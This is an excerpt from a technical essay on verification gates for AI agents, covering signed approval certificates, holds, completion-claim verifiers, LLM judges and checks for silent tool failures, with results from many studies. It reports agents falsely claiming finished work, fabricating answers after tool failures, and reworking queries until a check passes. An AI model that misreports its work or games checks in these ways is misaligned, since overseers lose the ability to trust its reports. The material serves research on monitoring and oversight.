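| Reject | The request differs from the certificate, or the certificate has expired or been used | The change doesn't run, and the broker signs a record of the failed check |
| Resubmit | The policy or the live system has changed since approval | The agent can seek a new certificate under current conditions |
| Fail closed | The broker can't find out whether someone has revoked the certificate | The broker blocks the change |
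| Escalate | An outage or emergency that the automatic process can't handle | An authorized person can sign an emergency override, which the agent can't do |

Repeating a rejected request is pointless, but a request that failed because the facts changed may succeed after a new review. The fail-closed response is less clear because the broker treats an unreachable revocation service like a revoked certificate, so an outage and a real revocation could both appear as "fail closed" in the log. Each record has a separate field for the reason, which should distinguish them if the software fills it in accurately.

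The single-use rule also errs on the side of blocking. The broker marks the certificate as used before it creates credentials. If the broker crashes and can't prove that no change took place, the agent needs a new certificate, which requires another review but prevents the same change from being made twice.

He and Yu injected nine kinds of fault, including altered requests, reused certificates and an unreachable revocation service, 1,000 times each. The broker blocked every one, but like Metere's test of the two-way check, this mainly shows that the code enforces its own rules. The broker added a median of about 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to a change on Amazon's cloud. Revocations took effect within 5.2 seconds, compared with the 12 hours between Firefox's updates.

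In a simulated workload, the strictest setting, which allows no change in the live system, rejected 4.2% of requests. At that rate, 10,000 requests would produce 420 new reviews. Many of the rejections were probably unnecessary, because the changes that triggered them included edits to descriptions and labels.

Two weaknesses remain even if every check works. The temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud last at least 15 minutes, so they stay valid after the check, though other controls limit what a thief could do with them. And because every change has to go through the broker, all the agents stop at once if the broker goes down, much as a Kubernetes webhook set to Fail can stop a cluster.

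### Receipts that another party can recompute

The organization that checks a fact may not be the one that acts on it. An insurer might pay an outside service to verify a claim such as "this building has working sprinklers". Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, proposes a signed receipt for this purpose. It contains the service's verdict, its confidence, the result of any adversarial test, and a decision to act or halt. The insurer's gate wouldn't have to trust that the service had applied its rules correctly:

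1. The gate checks the signature on the receipt.
2. It fetches the published rules that the receipt refers to and checks their fingerprint, so nobody can substitute different rules.
3. It applies those rules to the signed verdict, confidence and test result.
4. It compares its own answer with the decision in the receipt, and halts if they differ or if the receipt has expired.

The current rules allow an action only if the verdict is "verified", the confidence reaches a set threshold and the claim has passed an adversarial test. They always require a halt if the receipt is missing or unreadable.

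Recomputing the decision doesn't recheck the verdict. If the service wrongly concludes that the sprinklers work, the insurer's gate will apply the rules correctly to a false claim. In May 2026, an earlier version of a reference implementation scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for testing fact-checkers, so valid receipts with wrong verdicts could be common.

A receipt can also contain fingerprints of the sources behind the verdict. Someone with a copy of the inspection report could then confirm that the service had used that exact version. They couldn't tell whether the service had left out another report or whether a newer one had since appeared. The fingerprints are optional, and a receipt without them can still lead to "act", so an insurer that wants them has to require them itself.

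In the insurance case, a receipt issued before the second inspection would still have a valid signature and matching fingerprints after it. The draft prohibits using stale evidence to justify a new action, and measures the evidence's age from when the service retrieved it. But a report retrieved yesterday can already be out of date, so the gate would also need to react to new reports, as Bhadane and colleagues' gate does.

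The draft requires a service to mark a timeout or crash as an instrument failure, not as a finding about the claim. The published rules predate this requirement and do not use the mark. The gate could therefore recompute the decision as "act" if a service marked a check as an instrument failure but still reported "verified" with high confidence and a passed test. Krausz leaves this for a future version of the rules.

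Like Zagarella's proposal, this is an individual Internet-Draft with no status as a standard. The latest revision is dated 1 October 2026 and expires on 4 April 2027.

### Holding an action instead of denying it

When the signed statement of values is missing, a hold keeps the request open, whereas a denial would make the agent start again after the customer sends the statement. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes rules for holds in its method for testing agents. The released code checks some of these rules on fixed examples, but the paper doesn't claim that the method has been tested in practice.

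Under their rules, each required condition passes, fails or is unknown:

- If any condition fails, the gate denies the action.
- If an unknown needs a decision from someone with authority, the gate escalates.
- If waiting could settle the unknown, the gate holds the action.
- If every condition passes, the gate allows the action to proceed to a final check before it runs.

If more than one of the first three applies, the earliest on the list takes precedence. A policy that the insurer is not allowed to sell at all should therefore be denied immediately, because no further document could make it acceptable.

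A hold needs four details. For the missing statement, they might be:

| Part of the hold | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing condition | The file has no signed statement of values |
| What ends the hold | The customer's signed statement arrives |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. on Friday, when the quote lapses |
| What happens at the deadline | The gate escalates to the senior underwriter |

When a hold reaches its deadline, the gate can deny the action, escalate it or record it as unresolved, but it can't allow the action just because time has run out. The same rule would suit a model reviewer that times out, and the hold would end when the reviewer recovers.

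When the statement arrives, the gate runs every check again. Suppose the inspector reports the fourth exception on Wednesday and the statement arrives on Thursday. If the gate checked only for the statement, it would bind the policy on an approval that covered three exceptions. Running every check again finds the fourth exception. If the insurer had also withdrawn the agent's authority to bind policies on Wednesday, the gate would deny the action even though the statement had arrived.

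Some designs resume the original request instead. When a request needs approval, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves it in full, lets the agent do other work in the meantime, and continues from the same point after a person approves. This stops the agent from changing the parameters while approval is pending, but the steps described in the paper don't include rechecking the facts.

*Right to History* (2026) reruns every check on an approved action except the rule that caused the hold, which the person's approval has just resolved. It rechecks the agent's status and permissions because they may have changed during the wait. An insurer would probably want to combine the two designs by freezing the request and rechecking everything else.

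*Right to History* also treats silence as a rejection, but only if the operator has set a timeout. The action's cost stays reserved while the request is on hold, so without a timeout, a forgotten request could tie up part of the agent's budget indefinitely.

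## A gate on an agent's claim that its work is finished

In the insurance case, the hold ended when the customer's signed statement arrived. If the insurer had asked a second agent to collect and check the statement, the hold might have ended when that agent reported "done", even if the file contained no usable document.

An agent's claim that its work is finished changes no files, but it can close a ticket, start the next step in a workflow, or persuade people to stop checking the work. If one agent falsely reports that a trial restore of the backup worked, and another then deletes the production database, the loss is irreversible. A gate should therefore put a claim of "done" in the same action class as the most consequential step that the claim allows to proceed without another check.

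False reports can be detailed and confident. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify every part of a task. The agent replied that all 10 items were complete, but the developer then hit an error caused by a missing database column. An agent described in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done", but the code was on a different branch from the one the user was waiting for.

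Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Training may reward the appearance of finished work, and claiming to have finished takes little effort even when the work gets hard.

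### How often "done" is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for a run in which the agent claims to have finished the task but the state of the system shows otherwise. The study measured false success on two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In AppWorld, they write code to complete tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, then record "success" or "fail" in a database.

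| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs studied | 1,730 | 1,879 |
| False successes | 616 (36%) | 1,425 (76%) |
| Failures the agent admitted | 753 (44%) | 454 (24%) |
| Unclear | 361 (21%) | None |

Designing a gate requires knowing what share of "done" claims are false, but these percentages are shares of failures. The tau2-bench agents also had 8,146 successful runs. If they claimed completion in all of those, about 1 in 14 of their claims was false, not counting the unclear cases. In AppWorld, the agents recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those records were wrong. All 454 of their "fail" records were correct.

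The AppWorld figures come from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They also cover only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail" and leave out runs that ended without a status. On tau2-bench, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a builder can't assume one model's rate applies to another.

In the telecoms tasks, 3% of failures were false successes, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. The simulated telecoms customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. But there were only 15 false successes in that group, and the tasks differed in other ways.

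### Why a model that reads the transcript may not help

One remedy is to have a second model read the transcript and judge whether the agent finished. Advani evaluated such judges by AUROC. If a judge scores each run by how likely it is that the agent failed, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

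On tau2-bench, Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to rate a run as complete if the agent used confident language such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had succeeded.

If people could review only 10% of runs, they would have found 13% of the false successes using the best judge, barely more than by random selection. They would have found 72% using a simple classifier trained on word patterns, though half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The classifier was also much less accurate when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

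The best AUROC on AppWorld was only 0.54, but that figure is weaker evidence against the judges than it appears. Advani compared false successes with failures the agents had admitted, and the judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task. The correct answer was "no" for both groups, so a perfect judge would have given them the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. The tau2-bench result doesn't have this problem, but all five judges predate 2026, and newer models may do better.

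### An evidence packet and a read-only check

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system in which an agent can propose that a task is complete but can't declare it complete. The agent's proposal goes to a verifier with two main records:

- The claim packet states whether the work is finished or partial, who is responsible for it and which questions remain open.
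- The evidence packet lists the supporting references, their quality, and any evidence that is missing.

The system must create the claim packet before it presents an answer, so nobody can add the paperwork afterwards to justify a result. The verifier accepts a claim c only if eleven conditions all hold:

```
Accept(c) = 1  if and only if  φ1 and φ2 and ... and φ11
```

| Subject | Conditions |
|---|---|
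| The task | The claim matches the current goal and success criteria; nothing it relies on is out of date |
| The claim | A claim packet exists and declares the work finished |
| The check | Verification ran in the required mode |
| The evidence | It reaches the required minimum |
| Responsibility | The owner and the accountable party are clear; nobody has an active veto |
| Open problems | No blocker remains; someone has dealt with any serious warning; no recovery is under way |
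| Escalation | Any hard case that needed escalation went to a diagnostic reviewer before the final board |

The verifier is read-only, so it can't change the work it checks. If it could repair a faulty result and then approve it, the log wouldn't show whether the original claim had been true, and nobody independent would have checked the repair.

Suppose an agent claims to have tested the database backup, but its evidence packet shows that nobody compared the restored records with the live ones. If the required minimum includes that comparison, the verifier returns "blocked", which means the claim isn't acceptable yet but the task is recoverable. The system then creates a recovery packet that lists the problem, the next step and who must take it. Once that person or agent has made the comparison, the verifier checks the claim again.

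A missing evidence packet has the same effect as weak evidence, because the conditions can't all be met. The verifier can also return "failed", when the work can't safely continue, or "skipped", when verification ran without approving the claim and the system hasn't yet decided whether to recover or stop. In all three cases, the work isn't marked complete. Recording "skipped" explicitly keeps those cases in the statistics.

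The design also matches the amount of checking to the risk. A light mode handles narrow, clear tasks, while high-risk or ambiguous tasks need a diagnostic review and an early decision about how to roll back. Nguyen and Tran warn that the paperwork could take more effort than it saves on disposable tasks.

### What the case study measured

Nguyen and Tran's main result is that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events (99.5%) ended in success. This is the share of claims that passed the gate, so it doesn't measure how often the gate was right. The percentage leaves out one event that had no recorded outcome. Of all 1,801 events, 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting, and nearly all came from tests, drills or other activity outside production.

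Only 17 events came from production work. The verifier accepted nine and blocked eight. The released records contain only a generic reason for the blocks, so a reader can't tell whether the blocked work was actually unfinished. One task can also produce several events, such as a block followed by a success.

The study covers one system run by one operator, with no comparison group that worked without the gate. A short trial on a second project involved only four tasks. The evidence is good enough to show that someone can build this gate and inspect its decisions afterwards, and Nguyen and Tran claim no more than that. The study can't show how many false completions the gate prevents.

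### Checking the result instead of the record

A well-organized packet can still contain a false statement. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) therefore gives no verdict when the only support for a final result is a record of the work. *StructAgent* (2026) checks the result directly. In one of its tests, an agent had to enter 21 cities in a spreadsheet but claimed to be done after eight. The auditor checked the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were there.

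Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested a gate of this kind on a live data-storage service. In one task, an agent had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds. A separate program checked the number of bytes at the destination every three seconds. The gate accepted the agent's report only if the program had measured the right number before the deadline. Otherwise, the system either waited or told the agent to try again, depending on what seemed to have gone wrong.

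In 112 trials with the gate, half of them with a deliberate network delay, the system accepted 109 completions and ended three tasks as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, but they applied the same test as the gate, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed both. For the two models with billing data, the gate added 5–17% to running costs.

A single check of the result can also come too early. In a second task, agents had to delete a file from every site. A gate that read the state once, when the agent reported, would have accepted 9 of the 16 failed deletions. Orzechowski and colleagues found that the agent had done its own check before every false deletion report, so telling agents to check their work before reporting might not have been enough.

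### A verifier that could not block

Nguyen and Tran also ran a second verifier in shadow mode, meaning that it recorded "safe to proceed" or "block" for each claim but neither answer had any effect. It applied fixed rules to many of the same conditions as the main verifier, such as whether the packets existed and the owner was clear.

The published results look contradictory until the denominators are separated:

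| Result | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 98.58% | 1,526 of 1,548 | Agreement with the rules, among claims with a final outcome to compare |
| 0% | 0 of 1,526 | False successes, among claims the verifier called safe |
| 0.39% | 2 of 518 | Correct blocks, among claims it would have blocked |

The 2,044 predictions consist of 1,526 safe predictions and 518 blocks. The 1,548 claims with a comparable outcome are a subset of the same 2,044, chosen on a different basis. Nguyen and Tran warn that the two counts of 1,526 measure different things.

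The subset contains only 22 disagreements, yet 516 blocks count as incorrect. If an incorrect block is a disagreement, at least 494 of the 516 had no comparable final outcome. The 0.39% figure may be too low, because it seems to count a block as wrong when nobody recorded how the claim turned out. Among blocks with a known outcome, at most 2 of 24 would be correct, or about 8%, so most of the blocks were wrong on either figure.

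Nguyen and Tran kept the verifier advisory because of these false blocks, because they had no outside judgment of which claims were true, and because very few of the claims deserved a block. An advisory result could still prompt a closer look, since their main gate already required people or agents to deal with serious warnings.

Enforcing the gate would have held about a quarter of all claims. On the published count, 516 of those holds would have been needless and two correct, a ratio of 258 to 1. If each needless hold took ten minutes to clear (an invented figure), clearing them all would have taken 86 hours. Under the expected-loss rule, enforcement is worthwhile only if a false completion does more than 258 times as much harm as a needless hold. On the more generous count, the threshold is 11 times.

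The verifier might therefore have been worth enforcing for some claims. If "done" only closes a ticket that someone can reopen, a verifier with this record should probably continue to issue only warnings. If "done" allows a production database to be deleted, and a wrong deletion would do 500 times as much harm as a hold, even a 1 in 259 chance that the claim is false justifies the hold. But the sample had only two bad claims, so a builder shouldn't put much weight on that estimate.

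### Measuring "allow" and "block" separately

Taken at face value, the results show that the shadow verifier was always right when it allowed a claim and almost always wrong when it blocked one, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show. But the perfect record for "allow" is weak evidence, because there were only two bad claims to miss. A verifier that blocked a random quarter of claims would have caught both about 6% of the time. The true miss rate could be as high as 78%.

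The transcript judge that Orzechowski and colleagues tested had a similar imbalance, in a sample with many more bad claims. These are its results for the 56 file-copying trials without the gate or the deliberate delay:

| | Task missed the deadline | Task met the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reported completion | 21 | 24 |
| Judge accepted | 0 | 13 |
| Judge rejected | 19 | 16 |
| Judge's reply was unreadable | 4 | 4 |

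All 13 of the judge's acceptances were right, but only 19 of its 35 rejections were. An "allow" was therefore good evidence that the copy had arrived, but a "block" justified little more than another check. The judge's unreadable replies were split evenly between good and bad outcomes, so they gave little information. On the deletion task, the judge accepted nothing, and 44 of its 56 replies were unreadable. A gate that relied on it and failed closed would have rejected all 40 successful deletions.

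A builder can use a shadow trial to estimate how often the gate would block true claims and pass false ones before it stops any work. The gate lets every claim through during the trial, so someone can later check whether the claims it would have blocked were true. This is harder once the gate is enforced, because the agent may change a blocked claim before anyone assesses the original.

Such a trial would need about 29 bad claims, with none missed, to make a builder reasonably confident that the verifier misses fewer than 10% of bad claims. Roughly 1 in 1,000 claims in Nguyen and Tran's sample was bad, and at that rate the trial would need about 30,000 claims. Planting false claims is much faster, but they need to resemble the mistakes that agents really make. A shadow trial also can't show how agents would respond to being blocked. Finding that out requires a test that compares blocking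 with advising.

### When a mechanical check and a model disagree

A gate may use both a mechanical check, such as a test suite, and a model that reads the agent's report. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) proposes that a model's approval should never override a mechanical rejection.

The rule comes from systems that automatically improve a model's instructions. One model proposes a change, a second model, called the Teacher, grades it, and the software measures the results. In an early prototype, a proposed change replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for each. These defaults happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the system adopted the broken instructions. Error-handling code had turned missing verdicts into a favourable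 result, as in Gemini CLI's checker.

Wahi's rule has two stages:

```
Apply change p only if:   M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1
Keep it only if:          R(S with p) ≥ R(S)
```

M(p) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. S is the current set of instructions, and R is the measured pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks limit the size of a change, look for instructions for the model to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format is intact. The Teacher can still reject a change that passes them, for example if it hard-codes a test case instead of stating a general rule.

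A failed test would block an agent's claim that its work is finished, however persuasive the agent's summary was. If the tests passed, the model would still check whether they covered what the user had asked for. A missing verdict from the model would also block the claim, because the rule requires explicit approval.

Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds, and the second stage accounted for six of them. Those six changes had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. One of the other seven appears to be the placeholder incident. Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. A gate can use the second stage only if it can undo the step it allowed.

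Wahi acknowledges several gaps in the rule:

- Mechanical checks catch only what their author thought to list. An instruction to read a file could pass if its wording was unfamiliar.
- The Teacher is itself a model judge, and it reads text written to win its approval.
- After a rejection, the proposing model sees the Teacher's objections and can revise its change. The accepted version may be better, or just better at satisfying the Teacher.
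- The written instructions and the mechanical checks can drift apart. The proposing model's instructions allowed three examples per change, but the check rejected more than one, and this mismatch seems to explain two of the 13 rejections.

The last gap causes false blocks that no model can overrule. Nguyen and Tran's shadow verifier also used fixed rules, so giving it a veto on this principle would have made all 518 of its blocks final. A mechanical check is hard to sway with arguments, but its blocks can still be wrong, and a builder should measure how often they are wrong before making them final.

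## An experiment that separates evidence from enforcement

A mechanical check can allow a harmful action if the data it reads is wrong. Suppose a gate allows an agent to delete a database only if no customers are connected, and it queries a monitoring service for the number of active connections. If the service is down, the gate gets an error and can fail closed. But if the service doesn't recognize the word "active" and returns 0, the gate allows the deletion. In a silent failure like this, the tool call appears to succeed but returns an incomplete or wrong result. Nothing in the reply reveals the problem, so the rules for provider errors and malformed replies don't help.

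*SilentProbe* (2026) gives a real example from a search service that filters by job seniority and company size. A query for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 records. Writing "vice_president" instead of the service's term, "vp", returned 0. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the size filter. Every reply had a success code and no error. A silent failure can also cut a result short. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a service that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records".

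Agents often miss these failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models and counted a failure as noticed if the agent's next message treated it as a problem. Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit errors but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked, so they may have caught some of the wrong values by chance. Instructing one pair of models to check every tool result made no clear difference.

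### An error message that became a news report

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. One job used language models to look for patterns in about 290 notes each night and sent the user a digest. One night it went wrong like this:

1. An invalid character in some scraped text cut a request short, and the server rejected it with an error.
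2. The job wrote the error message to the same output stream as its findings.
3. The next step saved everything in that stream as findings.
4. A model looked for a pattern in the saved text, which was now full of error messages, and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
5. The job sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

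The error was explicit at step 1 but silent by step 3. Wu's most important fix was to send error messages to a separate stream. A gate that checked only whether the digest was complete and readable would have let it through.

Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent incidents, four of which ended in a plausible fabrication. People reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, while the system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none. The tests' low catch rate is partly a result of how Wu chose the incidents, because a failure that a test caught would not have been silent. The study also covers only one system, whose operators classified the incidents themselves.

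### Found, empty, failed or stale

In another of Wu's incidents, backups failed for 60 days. The operating system blocked the diagnostic tools as well as the backups, so the tools returned nothing, and the system recorded that as "normal/empty". Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes giving each piece of required evidence one of four statuses to prevent this kind of confusion. For the check on database connections, they would be:

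| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The lookup found a value | The service reports 12 connections, or a measured 0 |
| Empty match | The lookup worked but found no record | The service has no entry for this database |
| Lookup error | The lookup failed | The service timed out |
| Stale | The value is too old to use | The last reading is from yesterday |

If any required item isn't resolved, the agent must withhold its conclusion or escalate, and name what is missing. Software must never treat an empty match or a failed lookup as zero. An empty match can count as evidence of absence only if the source covers everything it should, such as a register that lists every database.

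Song's example is a program that allocates 600 kW of electricity demand between two data centres. One has 400 kW available, and the record for the other is missing. A version with a common coding shortcut treats the missing record as zero and reports a 200 kW shortage. Song's version reports insufficient evidence and names the data centre with no record. When the record contains a verified zero, both versions correctly report the shortage. The example has only three cases and no language model, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't measure how often it would help.

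The four statuses don't catch most silent failures. A search that ignored one of its filters still returns a number, so the software would label it "resolved", and the mistake would go unnoticed unless something tested the number.

### Asking for the same count in pieces

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built such a test and measured what happened when a gate did or didn't act on it. Their gate, SilentGuard, checks a tool's result before the agent can use it, whereas most gates in the earlier cases check an action before it runs.

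The researchers first sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services. Eleven services answered at least one of these requests without returning an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter, and in the worst case the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 results instead of 4,225. The researchers chose the mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often agents make them.

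The main experiment used a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. Each of 36 tasks asked how many records met two or three conditions, such as coming from a tumour and passing quality control. The catalogue returned only a count, so the agent couldn't inspect the records. Dip and colleagues introduced six faults, one at a time:

- dropping the last condition;
- never reporting more than 5;
- combining conditions with "or" instead of "and";
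- ignoring one field;
- ignoring "not";
- adding one to the count.

Each fault lasted for the whole run, so asking the same question again gave the same number. Seven open-weight models did every task twice under each fault and twice without one, for about 3,000 faulted runs and 500 fault-free runs per method.

The check uses an identity that must hold if the catalogue applies its filters correctly:

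```
count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)
```

Suppose 100 records come from tumours, and 70 of those records passed quality control while 30 didn't. The identity holds because 70 + 30 = 100. If the catalogue ignores the quality field, all three queries return 100, and the identity fails because 100 + 100 ≠ 100. The gate repeats the test for each condition, which takes at most six extra queries.

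### Four ways to use a judge

Dip and colleagues separated evidence from enforcement by using the same model, gpt-oss-120b, as a judge in four settings. The settings varied whether the judge saw the results of the extra queries, and whether its verdict went to the agent as advice or determined if the agent could use the count. When the judge could block, the gate withheld suspect counts and accepted only an answer based on a count the judge had approved. After two rejected answers, the gate recorded "unknown".

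| Method | Wrong, faulted runs | Correct, faulted runs | Unknown, faulted runs | Correct, fault-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Advises without check results | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 80.7% |
| Advises with check results | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Blocks without check results | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 83.7% |
| Blocks with check results | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
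| SilentGuard, with no judge | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The power to block was useless without the check results, because a wrong count looks just like a right one. The check results had almost no effect when they served only as advice. The judge understood them well enough to flag 82.4% of the faulted runs, but the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged.

Blocking with evidence prevented about nine in ten wrong answers but rarely replaced them with correct ones. In faulted runs, "unknown" answers rose from 11.4% to 90.4%, and correct answers fell from 17.4% to 3.5%. The judge also flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs, and letting it block reduced correct answers across all fault-free runs from 86.5% to 81.7%.

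Much of the loss on faulted runs probably comes from the fault that ignores "not". This fault breaks the check's own queries but leaves most of the requested counts correct. Without a judge, only 6.2% of the runs with this fault gave a wrong answer. A gate that relies on the identity therefore withholds many correct counts.

SilentGuard compares the counts in ordinary code. A language model adds little to checking whether two numbers add up to a third. If a result fails the check, the gate repeats the call once and withholds the number if it fails again. This produced fewer wrong answers than the blocking judge, and on fault-free runs it did no worse than having no guard. It took 18.9 seconds per faulted run, compared with 47.2 for the advising judge.

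Hiding the failed count also mattered. When the gate accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong (24.8% for one model). Agents often kept changing the query until some other count passed the check, then reported that count.

### When advice is enough

Agents that ignored warnings still became less confident. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning from an earlier version of the check, but the task required a number and they gave one. When Dip and colleagues added a prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. The result ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Without evidence, allowing that answer made almost no difference.

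Newer models also varied. Without a guard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulted runs. A warning and permission to abstain reduced that to 2.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna still gave wrong counts in 45.1% under the same conditions. With SilentGuard, none of the three GPT-5.6 models tested gave wrong counts in more than 1.4% of faulted runs. The researchers ran these tests on the internal platform of Genentech, the biotechnology company where they worked, and aren't allowed to release the logs.

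*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports better results from advice. A monitor checked the agent's answer against what its tools had returned, then told the agent what to correct and let it resubmit once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% without the monitor to 56.3% with it, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, with 2,100 faulted runs in each condition. Every task had another route to the answer, so a correction could direct the agent to it.

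The monitor helped much less when a tool returned only part of the data. Fabrication in those runs fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Advice still depends on evidence that something is wrong, and an answer calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

An explicit error can be the most useful advice. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real services, and 89.8% of their answers were wrong. SilentGuard cut this to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from checking each request against the service's published list of parameters and rejecting requests with unknown parameters before they ran, which gave the agent an error it could fix. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that agents report a failure honestly when told about it, and that most of the fabrication it measured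 came from leaving agents to infer the failure.

### The price of "unknown"

Blocking is worthwhile if the wrong answers it prevents cost more than the extra unknowns. If a correct answer costs nothing, "unknown" costs 1 and a wrong answer costs r, then:

```
average cost = r × (share wrong) + (share unknown)
```

The calculation also requires the shares of fault-free runs that ended in a wrong answer or in "unknown". Dip and colleagues don't report these directly, but their results for a mix with 25% faulted runs allow an estimate. In that mix, 91% of tasks got an answer when the judge advised, and 24.0% of those answers were wrong. When the judge blocked, 66% of tasks got an answer. The results for the mix suggest that about 5.4% of fault-free runs ended in a wrong answer and 8.1% in "unknown" when the judge advised, compared with about 3.1% and 15.2% when it blocked, and about 2.4% and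 12.7% with SilentGuard.

The table gives the cost of 1,000 runs, rounded to the nearest 10. Both judges have the check results.

| Runs with a fault | Cost of a wrong answer (r) | Judge advises | Judge blocks | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 530 | 420 | 380 |
| 25% | 10 | 2,270 | 730 | 560 |
| 1% | 2 | 200 | 220 | 180 |
| 1% | 10 | 690 | 470 | 370 |

At a 25% fault rate, blocking prevents about 180 wrong answers in 1,000 runs and adds about 251 unknowns, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 1.4 times as bad as no answer. About 72% of the answers it removes would have been wrong, so p in the expected-loss rule is 0.72. At a 1% fault rate, blocking prevents only about 29 wrong answers and adds 78 unknowns, which raises the threshold to about 2.7. At that rate, the judge should advise if r is 2 and block if r is 10.

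The figures for the 1% fault rate are much less certain, because they depend almost entirely on small differences between fault-free runs. If blocking prevented no wrong answers on those runs and only removed correct ones, the threshold would be about 8.5 instead of 2.7, while the threshold at the 25% rate would stay at about 1.4. SilentGuard's small advantage when the fault rate is 1% and r is 2 is also too uncertain to rely on.

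For a rough estimate in a draft, a wrong count may do little more harm than no count, so showing it with a warning could be reasonable. If the count determines whether a production database can be deleted, r might be 500, and blocking is better at either fault rate. But at the 25% rate, the blocking judge leaves about 340 of every 1,000 runs without an answer. If people had to review all of those, approval fatigue could make each "unknown" more harmful than the calculation assumes.

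### Faults the check can't see

The 1.7% figure applies to faults that break the identity in most cases. Dip and colleagues later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 counts through the gate without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong answers came from faults that left the identity intact. If a service gives wrong answers that agree with one another, no check built from those answers can detect the error, so the gate needs an independent source.

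The researchers also had the gate repair a failed count by calculating it another way. On the original six faults, this gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong. Withholding the count would be better there only if a wrong answer were about 45 times as harmful as no answer. On the new faults, however, the repair gave 102 wrong answers out of 216. Of its wrong repairs, 49 were marked as verified, so a later gate that relied on the mark would treat a guess as strong evidence.

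The main benchmark leaves out faults that clear up by themselves. In ToolMaze, a benchmark by other researchers, some faults affect only the first call to a tool. Sending every call twice and using the second reply completed 60.4% of the tasks with these faults, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But this method also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, so it is suitable only for calls that change nothing.

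Many tools have no exact identity to test. On ToolMaze, SilentGuard had only rules learned from past replies. Such rules can raise false alarms, so it issued warnings and never withheld a result. Even the count identity can fail on a healthy service if some records have missing values or the data changes between queries.

The tasks in the main benchmark were all read-only, and each ended when the agent gave its answer. The experiment therefore didn't test how an agent would handle "unknown" halfway through a job, when an unfinished change to a live system might do more harm than a slightly wrong number.
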